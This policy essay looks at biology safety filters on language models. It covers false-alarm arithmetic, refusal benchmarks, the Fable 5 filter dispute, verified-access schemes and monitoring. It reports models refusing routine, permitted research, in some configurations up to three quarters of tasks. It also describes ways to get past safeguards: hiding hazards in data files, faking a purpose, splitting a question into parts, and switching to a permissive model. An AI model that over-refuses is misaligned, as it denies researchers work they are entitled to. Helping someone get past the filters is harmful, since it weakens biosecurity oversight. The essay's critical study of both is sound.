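Hardly anyone at a university asks a model for help with a weapon. Even a filter with a low false-alarm rate will therefore block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate (the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless requests that it blocks). Of all requests, a share pd are harmful and blocked, and a share (1 − p)f are harmless and blocked. So the share of blocked requests that are harmful is:

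**pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)**

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter detects 90 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 9 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 560 blocked requests is harmful.

Catching all 10 harmful requests would barely change this, because the filter would still block 5,000 harmless ones. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.05 per cent, about 500 of the 509 blocked requests would still be harmless. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the filter could make only about nine false alarms per million requests.

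*PreAct-Bench* (2026) calls overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. People hear that a filter is 90 per cent accurate and assume that a blocked user is probably guilty. The share of blocked requests that are harmful depends heavily on who is using the service. If 8 per cent of all requests were harmful, about 94 per cent of the requests that the same invented filter blocked would be harmful. *PreAct-Bench* used that 8 per cent figure to test whether models could predict unethical actions by an AI system before they happened. Even at that rate, no model caught at least three quarters of the cases while keeping at least 70 per cent of its alarms correct.

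Some real filters perform worse than the invented rates. One safety classifier in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) caught 40 per cent of harmful items at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At those rates, it would stop 4 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones on the invented service. When the classifier reasoned before giving its verdict, it caught only 13.8 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, even though reasoning improved overall accuracy.

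Anthropic's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons do much better. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic, and that the new one flagged 0.05 per cent in a trial where it ran alongside the service. That is a drop from 3,800 requests per million to 500. If misuse is as rare as in the example, nearly all of these requests were probably harmless, but the figures don't show how many were.

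A filter can be worth having even if most of its blocks are mistakes. Stopping nine people from getting help with a biological weapon would justify a lot of inconvenience. How much inconvenience the filter causes depends on what happens after a block. If a slightly weaker model answers straight away, 5,000 false alarms do little harm, but suspending an account after a single alert would be indefensible when so few alerts are correct.

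### Who gets the false alarms

False alarms fall mostly on the few groups whose subject resembles the danger, so an average rate of 0.5 per cent can be misleading. Suppose that researchers in virology, toxicology and similar fields send 10,000 of the million requests, and that 4,000 of the 5,000 false alarms are theirs. The guardrail then wrongly blocks 40 per cent of their requests and about 0.1 per cent of everyone else's. The service's operator could publish the 0.5 per cent figure in good faith and never learn why virologists had stopped using the service.

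Some of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to block requests that are probably harmless but close to harmful ones, and calls this a safety margin. With this margin, someone who finds a small gap in the filter usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

At first, the filter blocked nearly all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model this way so that people in other fields could use it sooner. In August 2026 it rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. This mostly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Anthropic still blocks requests that it considers dual-use, including virology and toxicology,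 and doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research. The virologist's requests may therefore be refused almost as often as before.

Programmers had a similar experience. In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and acknowledged that the filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic's tests were right, the filter gives programmers more false alarms while preventing very little additional risk.

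A company can reduce false alarms by hiding a filter. Anthropic first used invisible safeguards on requests about developing frontier models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible filter to find its limits, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower. Anthropic then called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. That was the right decision, especially for researchers, who could otherwise mistake a hidden filter's effect for the model's own behaviour.

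### When a perfect guard can exist

Developers can improve their filters, but for some policies no filter can be perfect. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that, for a model that could produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if some program can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the policy.

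A program that decides whether any given text breaks the policy can serve as a perfect guard. Conversely, a perfect guard can be used to build such a program. Given any text, the program searches through the model's prompts and random choices until some combination produces that text, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every text. It then runs the guard on that output to determine whether the text breaks the policy.

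A ban on listed phrases passes this test because a program can check any text against the list, but a ban on code that would cause harm when run fails it. For example, code might carry out a long calculation and delete a hospital's files if the calculation ever finishes. The code is harmful only if the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can work this out in every case. Under such a ban, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

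Guards may still make few mistakes in practice, because the theorem covers all possible texts, however unlikely anyone is to produce them. Amer and colleagues point out that, for any policy and any pattern of ordinary use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted. It passes a long list of permitted texts and blocks the rest, though there is no general method for drawing up the list. Real models also have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it.

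The theorem therefore does not give the false-alarm rate that the virologist faces. Most of the refusals she gets have more ordinary causes, such as a vague policy, a deliberate safety margin, or a question that a dangerous person might also have asked. A low average error rate also gives little protection against attackers, because they look for the rare texts that the guard misclassifies.

Amer and colleagues advise against promising that a model will never produce output defined by its meaning or effect. A university should instead state which error rates it accepts, for what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. It can promise more about actions. For example, if a model controls laboratory equipment, a monitor that can stop any command before it runs can enforce a ban on particular commands exactly.

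### Monitoring and privacy

Nebula's operators at VU Amsterdam record how many tokens people use, which models they choose and how many users are active. According to Ahmed and colleagues, they deliberately don't log what people write. VU Amsterdam's *LLMs in research* also says that Nebula stores no conversations on its servers. The usage records can show a sudden jump in use, which might come from a stolen key or from someone processing a large batch of interview transcripts. Like the records of the Fontys gateway, they don't show what anyone asked, so nobody can reconstruct an incident afterwards.

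The error formula partly supports Nebula's choice. At the hypothetical service, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 harmless messages to find 9 harmful ones. Many of the harmless messages would contain unpublished ideas from virologists and security researchers, who would then have good reason to take their work elsewhere. Ahmed and colleagues add that records linking people to their prompts can create further duties under European privacy law and the EU's AI Act.

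An operator could keep the filter's verdicts without keeping the text it checked. Staff could then see, for example, that an account had triggered the biology filter 40 times in a day. This is a sensible minimum for a service with a filter, but staff couldn't tell from the count whether the user was an attacker or a vaccine researcher, so they would have to ask.

A promise not to log also depends on settings that administrators can change. CERIT-SC, a Czech computing centre, doesn't normally log requests and answers in its chat service, but stores them temporarily when administrators need to trace a fault. Only administrators can read them, and they disappear at the next restart.

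The promise doesn't cover requests that a gateway sends to a company. According to GWDG's *Data Privacy Notice*, an external provider receives the conversation history and any stored memories, while the centre processes requests to its own models in-house. By default, OpenAI keeps logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Customers need its approval for an exemption and are then responsible for making sure their users follow its rules. For the Fable models, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days, including when customers buy access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though some eligible customers have a temporary exemption. So if Nebula's gateway forwards a prompt to one of these companies, the company may keep a copy even though the university has chosen not to.

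Both companies are developing alternatives, after businesses objected to having sensitive data retained. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted their positions in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks across related requests that tell OpenAI's staff what type of activity was found without showing them the text. Anthropic followed with a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that Anthropic's software looks for patterns of misuse and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them.

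These designs limit what the companies' employees can read, but someone at the university still has to investigate the alerts. The large banks that helped shape Anthropic's version have security departments for this work. Blablador's team has four people, and they would be reading the work of the researchers they serve.

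## How often guardrails block legitimate research

Two groups measured refusals in biology in 2026, and their main results seem to contradict each other. BioSecBench-Refusal, which used research tasks, found that some configurations of leading models refuse up to three quarters of routine work. BioTIER, which used single questions, found that nearly every model answers nearly every harmless question. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because nine of the ten models in BioSecBench-Refusal also appear in BioTIER.

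### Refusals of research tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, opening files and running programs as it goes. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 107 biology tasks. Fourteen specialists adapted 61 of these, all routine, from published research. In one, the agent has to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. The other 46 tasks are fictional and have a hazard hidden in the attached data. For example, a user asks for help producing the protein in an attached file, and the agent can discover that it is a toxin only by inspecting the sequence.

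The ten models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Six of them ran in two harnesses (the software that lets a model open files and use tools), which made 16 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task three times.

Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the tasks with a hidden hazard. Claude Opus models refused most often on both. A good guardrail would refuse few routine tasks and most hazardous ones, but nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

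Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which stopped the request before the model could reason about it. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks and the model itself declined 4 per cent. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mostly to wording. The routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen", while the dangerous detail in the hazardous tasks was in a data file.

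That is probably right, but the design also partly explains the result. The specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while many routine tasks came from fields where such words are normal. If the hazardous requests had been blunt, the filters would probably have blocked more of them than of the routine ones.

The researchers also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of the hidden hazards, compared with 13 per cent before. But in one harness GPT-5.5 also rejected 20 per cent of the routine tasks, on top of the 40 per cent that the filter blocked. Asking it to consider risk seems to have made it more cautious about all tasks. These figures are rough because the filters had already blocked so many tasks that few were left to judge.

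Some refusals of routine tasks may be reasonable. Wintermute and colleagues say that the tasks are not perfectly safe, and that refusing one applies a stricter standard than the journal that published the method did. The companies behind the benchmark would benefit from looser filters. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the benchmark's authors, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that when he uses frontier AI for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration". Only two of the 107 tasks are public, which is sensible for security but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how routine the others are.

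### Refusals of single questions

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 questions to 52 models from ten developers. Most of the researchers work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions and sorted them into three classes according to who should get an answer.

| Class | Questions | Who should get an answer | Example |
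|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Nobody except a few safety testers | Getting around the screening of DNA orders |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Researchers whom someone has verified | Isolating a virus from bat droppings |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone | Telling antibodies from a vaccine and from an infection apart |

Each model got every question ten times, without tools or follow-up questions. A block by the company's filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three other models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, while vague remarks counted as a refusal.

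Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of the related-biology questions. The clearest exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 76.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 78.7 per cent.

On the 398 questions in the two restricted classes, refusal rates ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The strictest open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1 per cent. Nearly all the models had a gap in their refusals on one catastrophe-avoidance topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name. Most answered all 12 questions on it, and even Sonnet 4.6 answered half.

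Marshall and colleagues argue that the strict models err mainly on harmless questions close to dangerous subjects. Their counts only partly support this. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 23 of the 60 questions close to dangerous subjects, but it also refused 10 of the 84 on ordinary biology, including half of the protein engineering questions. That second rate, about one in eight, is high for scientists whose work is far removed from dangerous pathogens.

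### Why the results differ

GPT-5.5 answered at least about 98 per cent of BioTIER's harmless questions, but the model or its filter refused 44 per cent of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. Most of the gap probably comes from the benchmarks' different definitions of legitimate research.

In one of BioTIER's dual-use questions, a user wants help with a protocol because their virus grows less well over repeated rounds of culture. This is an ordinary problem in a virology laboratory. BioTIER counts a refusal as correct because the model can't tell whether the user is a virologist. BioSecBench-Refusal counts comparable work from published papers as routine, so refusing to help with it raises a model's routine refusal rate.

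Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 146 of BioTIER's 149 dual-use questions and 33 of its 144 related-biology questions. A virologist with legitimate reasons to ask all 293 would be refused on 61 per cent of them, well within the range that Wintermute and colleagues found. BioTIER's low over-refusal rates therefore reflect the general public's experience and are a poor guide to how often a specialist in a sensitive field is refused.

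Agents also give a filter more chances to make a mistake. A single question is filtered once, but an agent calls the model again after each file it opens and each program it runs, and a block at any step can end the task. If each step has an independent probability f of a false alarm, a task with n steps avoids false alarms with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would be excellent on BioTIER but would stop about a third of 20-step tasks. The real effect is probably smaller, because the steps of a task share much of their text, so a filter that passes one step is likely to pass the next.

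Refusals still depend more on a task's subject than on its number of steps. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), another test of agents, only GPT-5.4 ever refused to program a laboratory robot. But GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at a task about evading DNA-order screening, even though the prompt disguised the task's purpose. So the leading models can recognize some disguised requests, at least when the clues are in the request itself.

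The two groups also tested different guardrails. Wintermute and colleagues used recent models from four companies, all of which run their own filters. BioTIER's 52 models include old ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and many open-weight models that refuse few requests of any kind. Including these models raises the number that answer harmless questions, but it doesn't show that a strict guardrail can let those questions through.

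Neither group took its questions from a sample of what researchers ask, so neither result gives the share of a biologist's requests that guardrails block. Neither group measured how useful an answer was or how much a refusal disrupted the work, so a wrong protocol counts the same as a correct one, and a refusal that wasted ten seconds counts the same as one that ended a project. Both groups covered only biology, so their results are of little use for estimating how often guardrails would block a historian who studies propaganda.

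### Safeguards that change within weeks

Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026 with the same questions and grading. The table shows the share of the 398 restricted questions that each model refused.

| Model | First run, May 2026 | Second run, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

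SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes these as changes during the three months in which the team finished the evaluation and wrote the paper, but the two runs of each model were only five to seven weeks apart. Gemini's change came from a filter. None of its refusals came from Google's API in May, but almost all did in July.

SecureBio cites Gemini as evidence that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions, since its score on related biology barely moved. This is true for the general public, but the changes were spread across both restricted classes, so in July Gemini probably no longer answered some of a virologist's dual-use questions that it had answered in May.

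A university that tests a model before adding it to its gateway therefore learns only how the guardrails behave that month. It could keep a few dozen real questions from its own biologists and rerun them every few weeks at very little cost. It could also use the results to warn researchers whose experiments depend on the model behaving the same way throughout.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

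Neither benchmark includes Claude Fable 5, whose biology filter drew the loudest complaints of the year. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it said that Fable would pass most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. The company no longer thought that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough. In one of its tests, the underlying model had outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

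Complaints began almost at once. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the filter flagged the word "cancer", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Silicon Canals reported that journalists at The Verge and Business Insider had set off the filter by asking what mitochondria are. It also reported that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling had triggered it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by typing only "Hello". The cause may have been the researcher's project files rather than the greeting, since the filter also checks those files and a disease modeller's could easily contain enough biology to set it off.

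Anthropic had said at launch that its filters trigger, on average, in less than 5 per cent of sessions. The complaints are compatible with that figure, because if 3 per cent of sessions were about biology, the filters could interrupt every one of them and the average might still be below 5 per cent. Biologists would have learned far more from a separate figure for biology.

Anthropic also argued that when Fable's filter passes a question to Opus 4.8, an answer from that model is much better than a refusal. That holds for a student who asks about mitochondria, but Opus 4.8 would probably refuse a virologist's dual-use question. It consistently refused all but 4 of the 149 dual-use questions in BioTIER.

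The switch caused a different problem for people testing Fable. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the text of the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs could report Opus 4.8's answers as Fable's.

In August, Anthropic defended the broad filter by saying that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. That is a fair reason to launch with a crude filter, provided the company improves it quickly. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, describes August's 85 per cent reduction more narrowly, as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Questions from life sciences research and development still go to Opus models. Anthropic's help page still lists drug design among the affected subjects for Fable 5.2.

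Researchers have gained more from a better substitute, Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 answers biology questions without a further switch to another model because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in this field. Neither benchmark tested Opus 5, so it is unclear how many dual-use questions it refuses.

### Moving to a less guarded model

Researchers and attackers can both switch to another model when one refuses a request. If they do, the filter wastes the researchers' time without protecting anyone.

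Marshall and colleagues measured how much switching between models would help. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, and a combination of six models answered 388, so a user needs to find only one permissive model. Switching among the stricter companies' models would help less. The July versions of GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together answered about 60 per cent of the questions, and adding Opus 4.8 did not increase the total. SecureBio concedes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

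At a university, switching models can be as easy as choosing another from the menu. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers switch after a refusal, since both benchmarks tested models and did not follow users.

How much a user loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far those models lag behind. SecureBio puts the lag at around four months, using a figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That figure is the average for general capability since January 2026, and the lag may be longer for particular skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. None of these figures is specific to biology.

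The best reply to the objection is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. An attacker who switches from Fable to an open-weight model loses whatever Fable could do that the weaker model can't. If the gap persists, each new closed model with a good filter keeps its newest abilities away from attackers for several more months. Anthropic similarly says it probably can't prevent every jailbreak of its filters, but wants to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone uses them at scale. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable's filters without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for nearly any request. Anthropic reports this result in its account of the cybersecurity filters, so it is weaker evidence about the biology filters.

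The case for deterrence is weaker. A filter may put off someone who is merely curious or careless, but a determined attacker can switch to an open-weight model on their own machine, where no company can review their requests. The filter may then do little more than remove the chance that someone notices them.

Switching to a weaker model may also hurt novices more than experts. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether DeepSeek's 379 answers were correct. A virologist can often spot and correct a bad protocol, whereas a beginner may follow it and fail. A filter on the stronger model is therefore somewhat more useful against beginners, but it does little against a trained biologist with bad intentions, who can check a weaker model's answers.

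The objection is therefore convincing wherever an open-weight model would answer just as well. Sending questions about mitochondria to a weaker model protected nobody, and Anthropic was right to narrow the filter. The objection is much less convincing for work that only the strongest models can do, such as designing new proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target. Researchers who need a model for that work lose the most, because they have no open-weight substitute. They can now apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but Anthropic has to vet them first.

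## Giving verified researchers fewer restrictions

A filter works only from text, and two people with opposite intentions can type the same question. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine designer and someone who wants to alter a virus to evade antibodies need to know this.

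Some safety systems try to infer the user's purpose from the rest of the conversation, but an attacker can easily claim to work on vaccines or split a dangerous question into several ordinary ones that a filter would allow. Wybitul concludes that an operator needs evidence that users can't easily fake, such as an official identity document, a job at a known institution or a government certificate for handling pathogens. Under verified access, people who pass such a check face fewer restrictions than everyone else.

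### How good a check has to be

A short calculation shows what a check has to achieve. Let p be the probability that the person asking is malicious, C the cost of refusing a legitimate user, and H the harm of helping a malicious one. If the operator refuses, the expected cost is (1 − p)C, because a refusal costs something only when the user is legitimate. If the operator answers, the expected harm is pH. Refusing is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(C + H) > C, so the operator should refuse when:

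**p > C / (C + H)**

Suppose a virologist loses a morning's work when the model refuses a request, and helping a malicious user does 10,000 times as much harm on average, counting both the many who would fail anyway and the few who would cause a disaster. The operator should then refuse if more than about 1 in 10,000 of the people who ask are malicious. If the rate is 1 in 2,000, it should refuse even though almost everyone it refuses is honest.

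Suppose 2,000,000 people ask for fewer restrictions, and 1,000 of them are malicious. The operator could require either an institutional email address or proof of a specific project. Eighty per cent of the honest people can meet each requirement, but 40 per cent of the malicious ones can provide the email address and only 2 per cent can provide the proof.

| Group | Malicious | Honest | Share malicious | Decision |
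|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 1,000 | 1,999,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Refuse |
| People who pass the email check | 400 | 1,599,200 | 1 in 4,000 | Refuse |
| People who pass the project check | 20 | 1,599,200 | 1 in 80,000 | Answer |
| People who fail the project check | 980 | 399,800 | 1 in 400 | Refuse |

With these invented numbers, a check changes the decision only if honest people are at least five times as likely as malicious ones to pass it. The email check doesn't meet this threshold. The project check does, but nearly 400,000 honest people fail it, perhaps because their institutions can't supply the paperwork.

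Verification can also raise H. Someone who passes a demanding check probably has training and a laboratory, so a malicious person who passes could do much more harm with the answer. If H is ten times higher for this group, the threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the operator should refuse even the people who passed the project check. But a refusal may also take more time from these people. If they lose two mornings instead of one, the threshold rises to about 1 in 50,000, and the operator should answer them.

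The rule is useful for finding the assumption a decision depends on, but it can't settle an actual case because nobody knows the real values of p and H. For instance, H should include only the marginal risk, so if an attacker could get the same answer from an open-weight model, the operator may as well answer everyone without verification.

### Unlocking refused topics, or locking open ones

Wybitul proposes that experts sort a field's knowledge into categories and choose a check for each. In his example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge. Getting protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, requires an identity check, which costs less than $2 per person. Getting information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate.

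When a filter detects a request in a restricted category, the system looks up the user's credentials. If the user lacks the right one, the system can refuse and explain which check is missing. If the filter can't classify the request with confidence, the system can answer but keep fuller records and send the exchange for review.

Developers could use this scheme to unlock answers they now refuse to everyone. This use is hard to object to, because a legitimate user who dislikes the check can ignore it and be no worse off. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, and argues that safety need not suffer if the check is strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. But it is hard to say whether any check is that strict.

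Restricting topics that are now open would require honest users to get verified to keep their access. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of requests. Like an average false-alarm rate, this figure doesn't show how much of the burden falls on biologists. But a biologist needs to pass the check only once, whereas false alarms can interrupt her work every day. Honest users who can't pass would remain locked out of those topics.

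Access controls also share some of the weaknesses of filters. If the filter misses a hazard hidden in a data file, the system never checks the user's credentials. Some knowledge may also be hard to classify. Experts can divide the work of growing a dangerous pathogen into obtaining it, culturing it, purifying it and running the equipment, but Wybitul accepts that harmless research may need each of those steps.

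### Checking the person, the institution or the project

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, sets out stricter checks for riskier tools. It covers programs trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. Anyone may download a tool at risk level 1, such as a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact. At level 2, the developer checks the user's email address and affiliation. At level 3, the developer also confirms the user's identity by phone, video call or official document, and looks for publications or other signs that the user belongs to the scientific community.

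Level 4 also requires evidence of a specific project. The developer might ask for grant papers or speak to a colleague who knows the researcher's plans. Carter and Butchello's example of a level 4 tool is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data.

Much of this approach comes from companies that make DNA to order and screen their customers. For risky orders, those companies often go further and ask for a biosafety officer's signature. The difference is reasonable because the companies ship physical DNA, while the software produces only designs.

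A general language model is hard to assign to one of the four levels, because it may help one person with an essay and another with a virus. Wybitul's method of rating topics suits it better. A university that hosts both a chat model and a specialised protein-design model might need both methods.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose in *Know Your Scientist* that research institutions do most of the checking. They take the idea from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to know their customers. A researcher applies through her employer, which confirms her identity, role and purpose and vouches for her. The organisation that hosts the tool decides which institutions to trust, and turns away anyone who is on a government exclusion list or has a conviction under biological weapons laws. An institution can also sponsor visiting scholars and independent researchers. If it repeatedly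 vouches for people who cause problems, all its researchers may lose access.

Feldman and colleagues focus on the user because no program can yet reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous. An employer also knows far more about a researcher than a software company could learn from a form. But the threat of losing access for everyone gives a university a good reason to vet people carefully and an equally good reason to keep quiet if it later discovers misuse. A host could reduce the incentive to hide misuse by treating a university more leniently when it reports its own researcher than when the host discovers the problem.

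OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also starts with the institution. As of mid-2026, it was limited to select institutions that already had service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, along with the intended use. Applicants ask their OpenAI account representative for a form, so a virologist whose university has no agreement has no obvious way to apply.

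When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it said that trusted access for vetted researchers would cover the dual-use work the filter still blocked, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. The Life Sciences Verification Program followed in September, with a Standard grant and a High-risk grant. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's biology access programme, which the company developed in partnership with the US government. Anthropic describes the users it admits as vetted organisations, but does not explain on the model's page how it vets them.

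Two kinds of grant make sense under the refusal rule. The more harm an answer could do, the lower the threshold for refusing it, so the developer needs better evidence about the person asking.

### What approval unlocks

Carter and Butchello propose lowering the evidence requirements by one level when a developer offers a tool through an API instead of as a download. Their example of a level 3 tool designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that can evade existing immunity. A scientist could use it through an API after a check of her email address and affiliation. To download it, she would also have to prove her identity, give a reason, and agree not to share it.

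Google DeepMind already splits access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, in a similar way. Anyone can use a hosted version, while people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

Approval usually removes only some of a language model's refusals. OpenAI lets approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but still blocks anything associated with weapons or other acute risks. In BioTIER's terms, OpenAI opens some of the dual-use class and keeps the catastrophe-avoidance class closed. This division is sensible, though the two classes can be hard to separate in practice. For example, a method for getting around immunity may belong to either, depending on the virus.

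Anthropic gives approved users Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. How much they gain depends on their field. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agents on scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. A researcher whose work resembles that test would gain almost nothing by applying for access.

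A protein designer would gain much more, but perhaps mostly from the removal of filters and less from the stronger model. On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent, and the less capable Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent without its safeguards. This is weak evidence because it comes from one test, but it suggests that a developer could help many biologists by relaxing the filters on a model it considers less dangerous.

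Anthropic gives verified cybersecurity researchers fewer restrictions. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Every tier includes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and a Mythos model. The company's reasoning is the same as in biology, since the skill that helps a defender find and repair a flaw also helps an attacker find it.

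### Monitoring approved users

A check at admission can't detect accounts stolen later or researchers whose intentions change, so all the designs include some monitoring after approval.

Several experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello thought that even simple monitoring would help, such as watching for an unusual number or pattern of requests. A host could then ask its heaviest users for more proof of who they are. Feldman and colleagues would compare each user's activity with their stated purpose. If a vaccine researcher generates sequences that resemble influenza proteins, the system flags them, a reviewer sees that they match the project, and the researcher continues. If someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes generates the same sequences, the mismatch leads to a more serious review, although only a person can suspend an account.

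This comparison makes alerts much more useful than a filter alone would. Reviewers who received all 4,000 false alarms from the virologists and toxicologists in the earlier example would soon stop reading them. If they received only the alerts that didn't fit an approved project, they might have a few dozen to read, and they would have a specific question to ask about each.

The comparison with banking is imperfect because biological attacks are much rarer than fraud. Banks see enough fraud to learn which patterns predict it, but a company could run a verification programme for ten years and never learn whether its checks work.

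Monitoring also requires researchers to give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. It lets some cybersecurity customers keep an existing exemption until customers can store the records on their own systems, but it mentions no such option for life scientists. A laboratory with unpublished results or patient data may therefore have to choose between using the best model and following its own confidentiality rules.

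| Design | What the operator checks | What approval unlocks | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wybitul | Identity or certificate, depending on the topic | Answers in one category | Fuller records and review of uncertain cases |
| Carter and Butchello | Affiliation, then identity and scientific standing, then the project | One biological tool, through an API or as a download | Patterns of use and screening of requests |
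| Feldman and colleagues | The institution, which vouches for the person and purpose | Biological design tools | Screening of outputs, activity over time, human review |
| OpenAI | The institution's contract and controls, and the intended use | More detailed dual-use answers | Monitoring for abuse |
| Anthropic | The organisation | Mythos 5.2 | Data kept for 30 days by default |

### Scientists whose purpose nobody could establish

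These designs are mostly based on the assumption that a real scientist at a real institution is safer than a stranger. That is probably true on average, since most scientists with a laboratory want to do their jobs, and few people who want to cause harm have access to one. But the few scientists who do want to cause harm could do far more damage than the average stranger.

*Detecting and Countering Misuse of AI*, a report by Anthropic (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report includes five case studies of dual-use biology. In each, scientists used Claude for research that might have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic banned accounts but could not determine what the scientists were trying to do.

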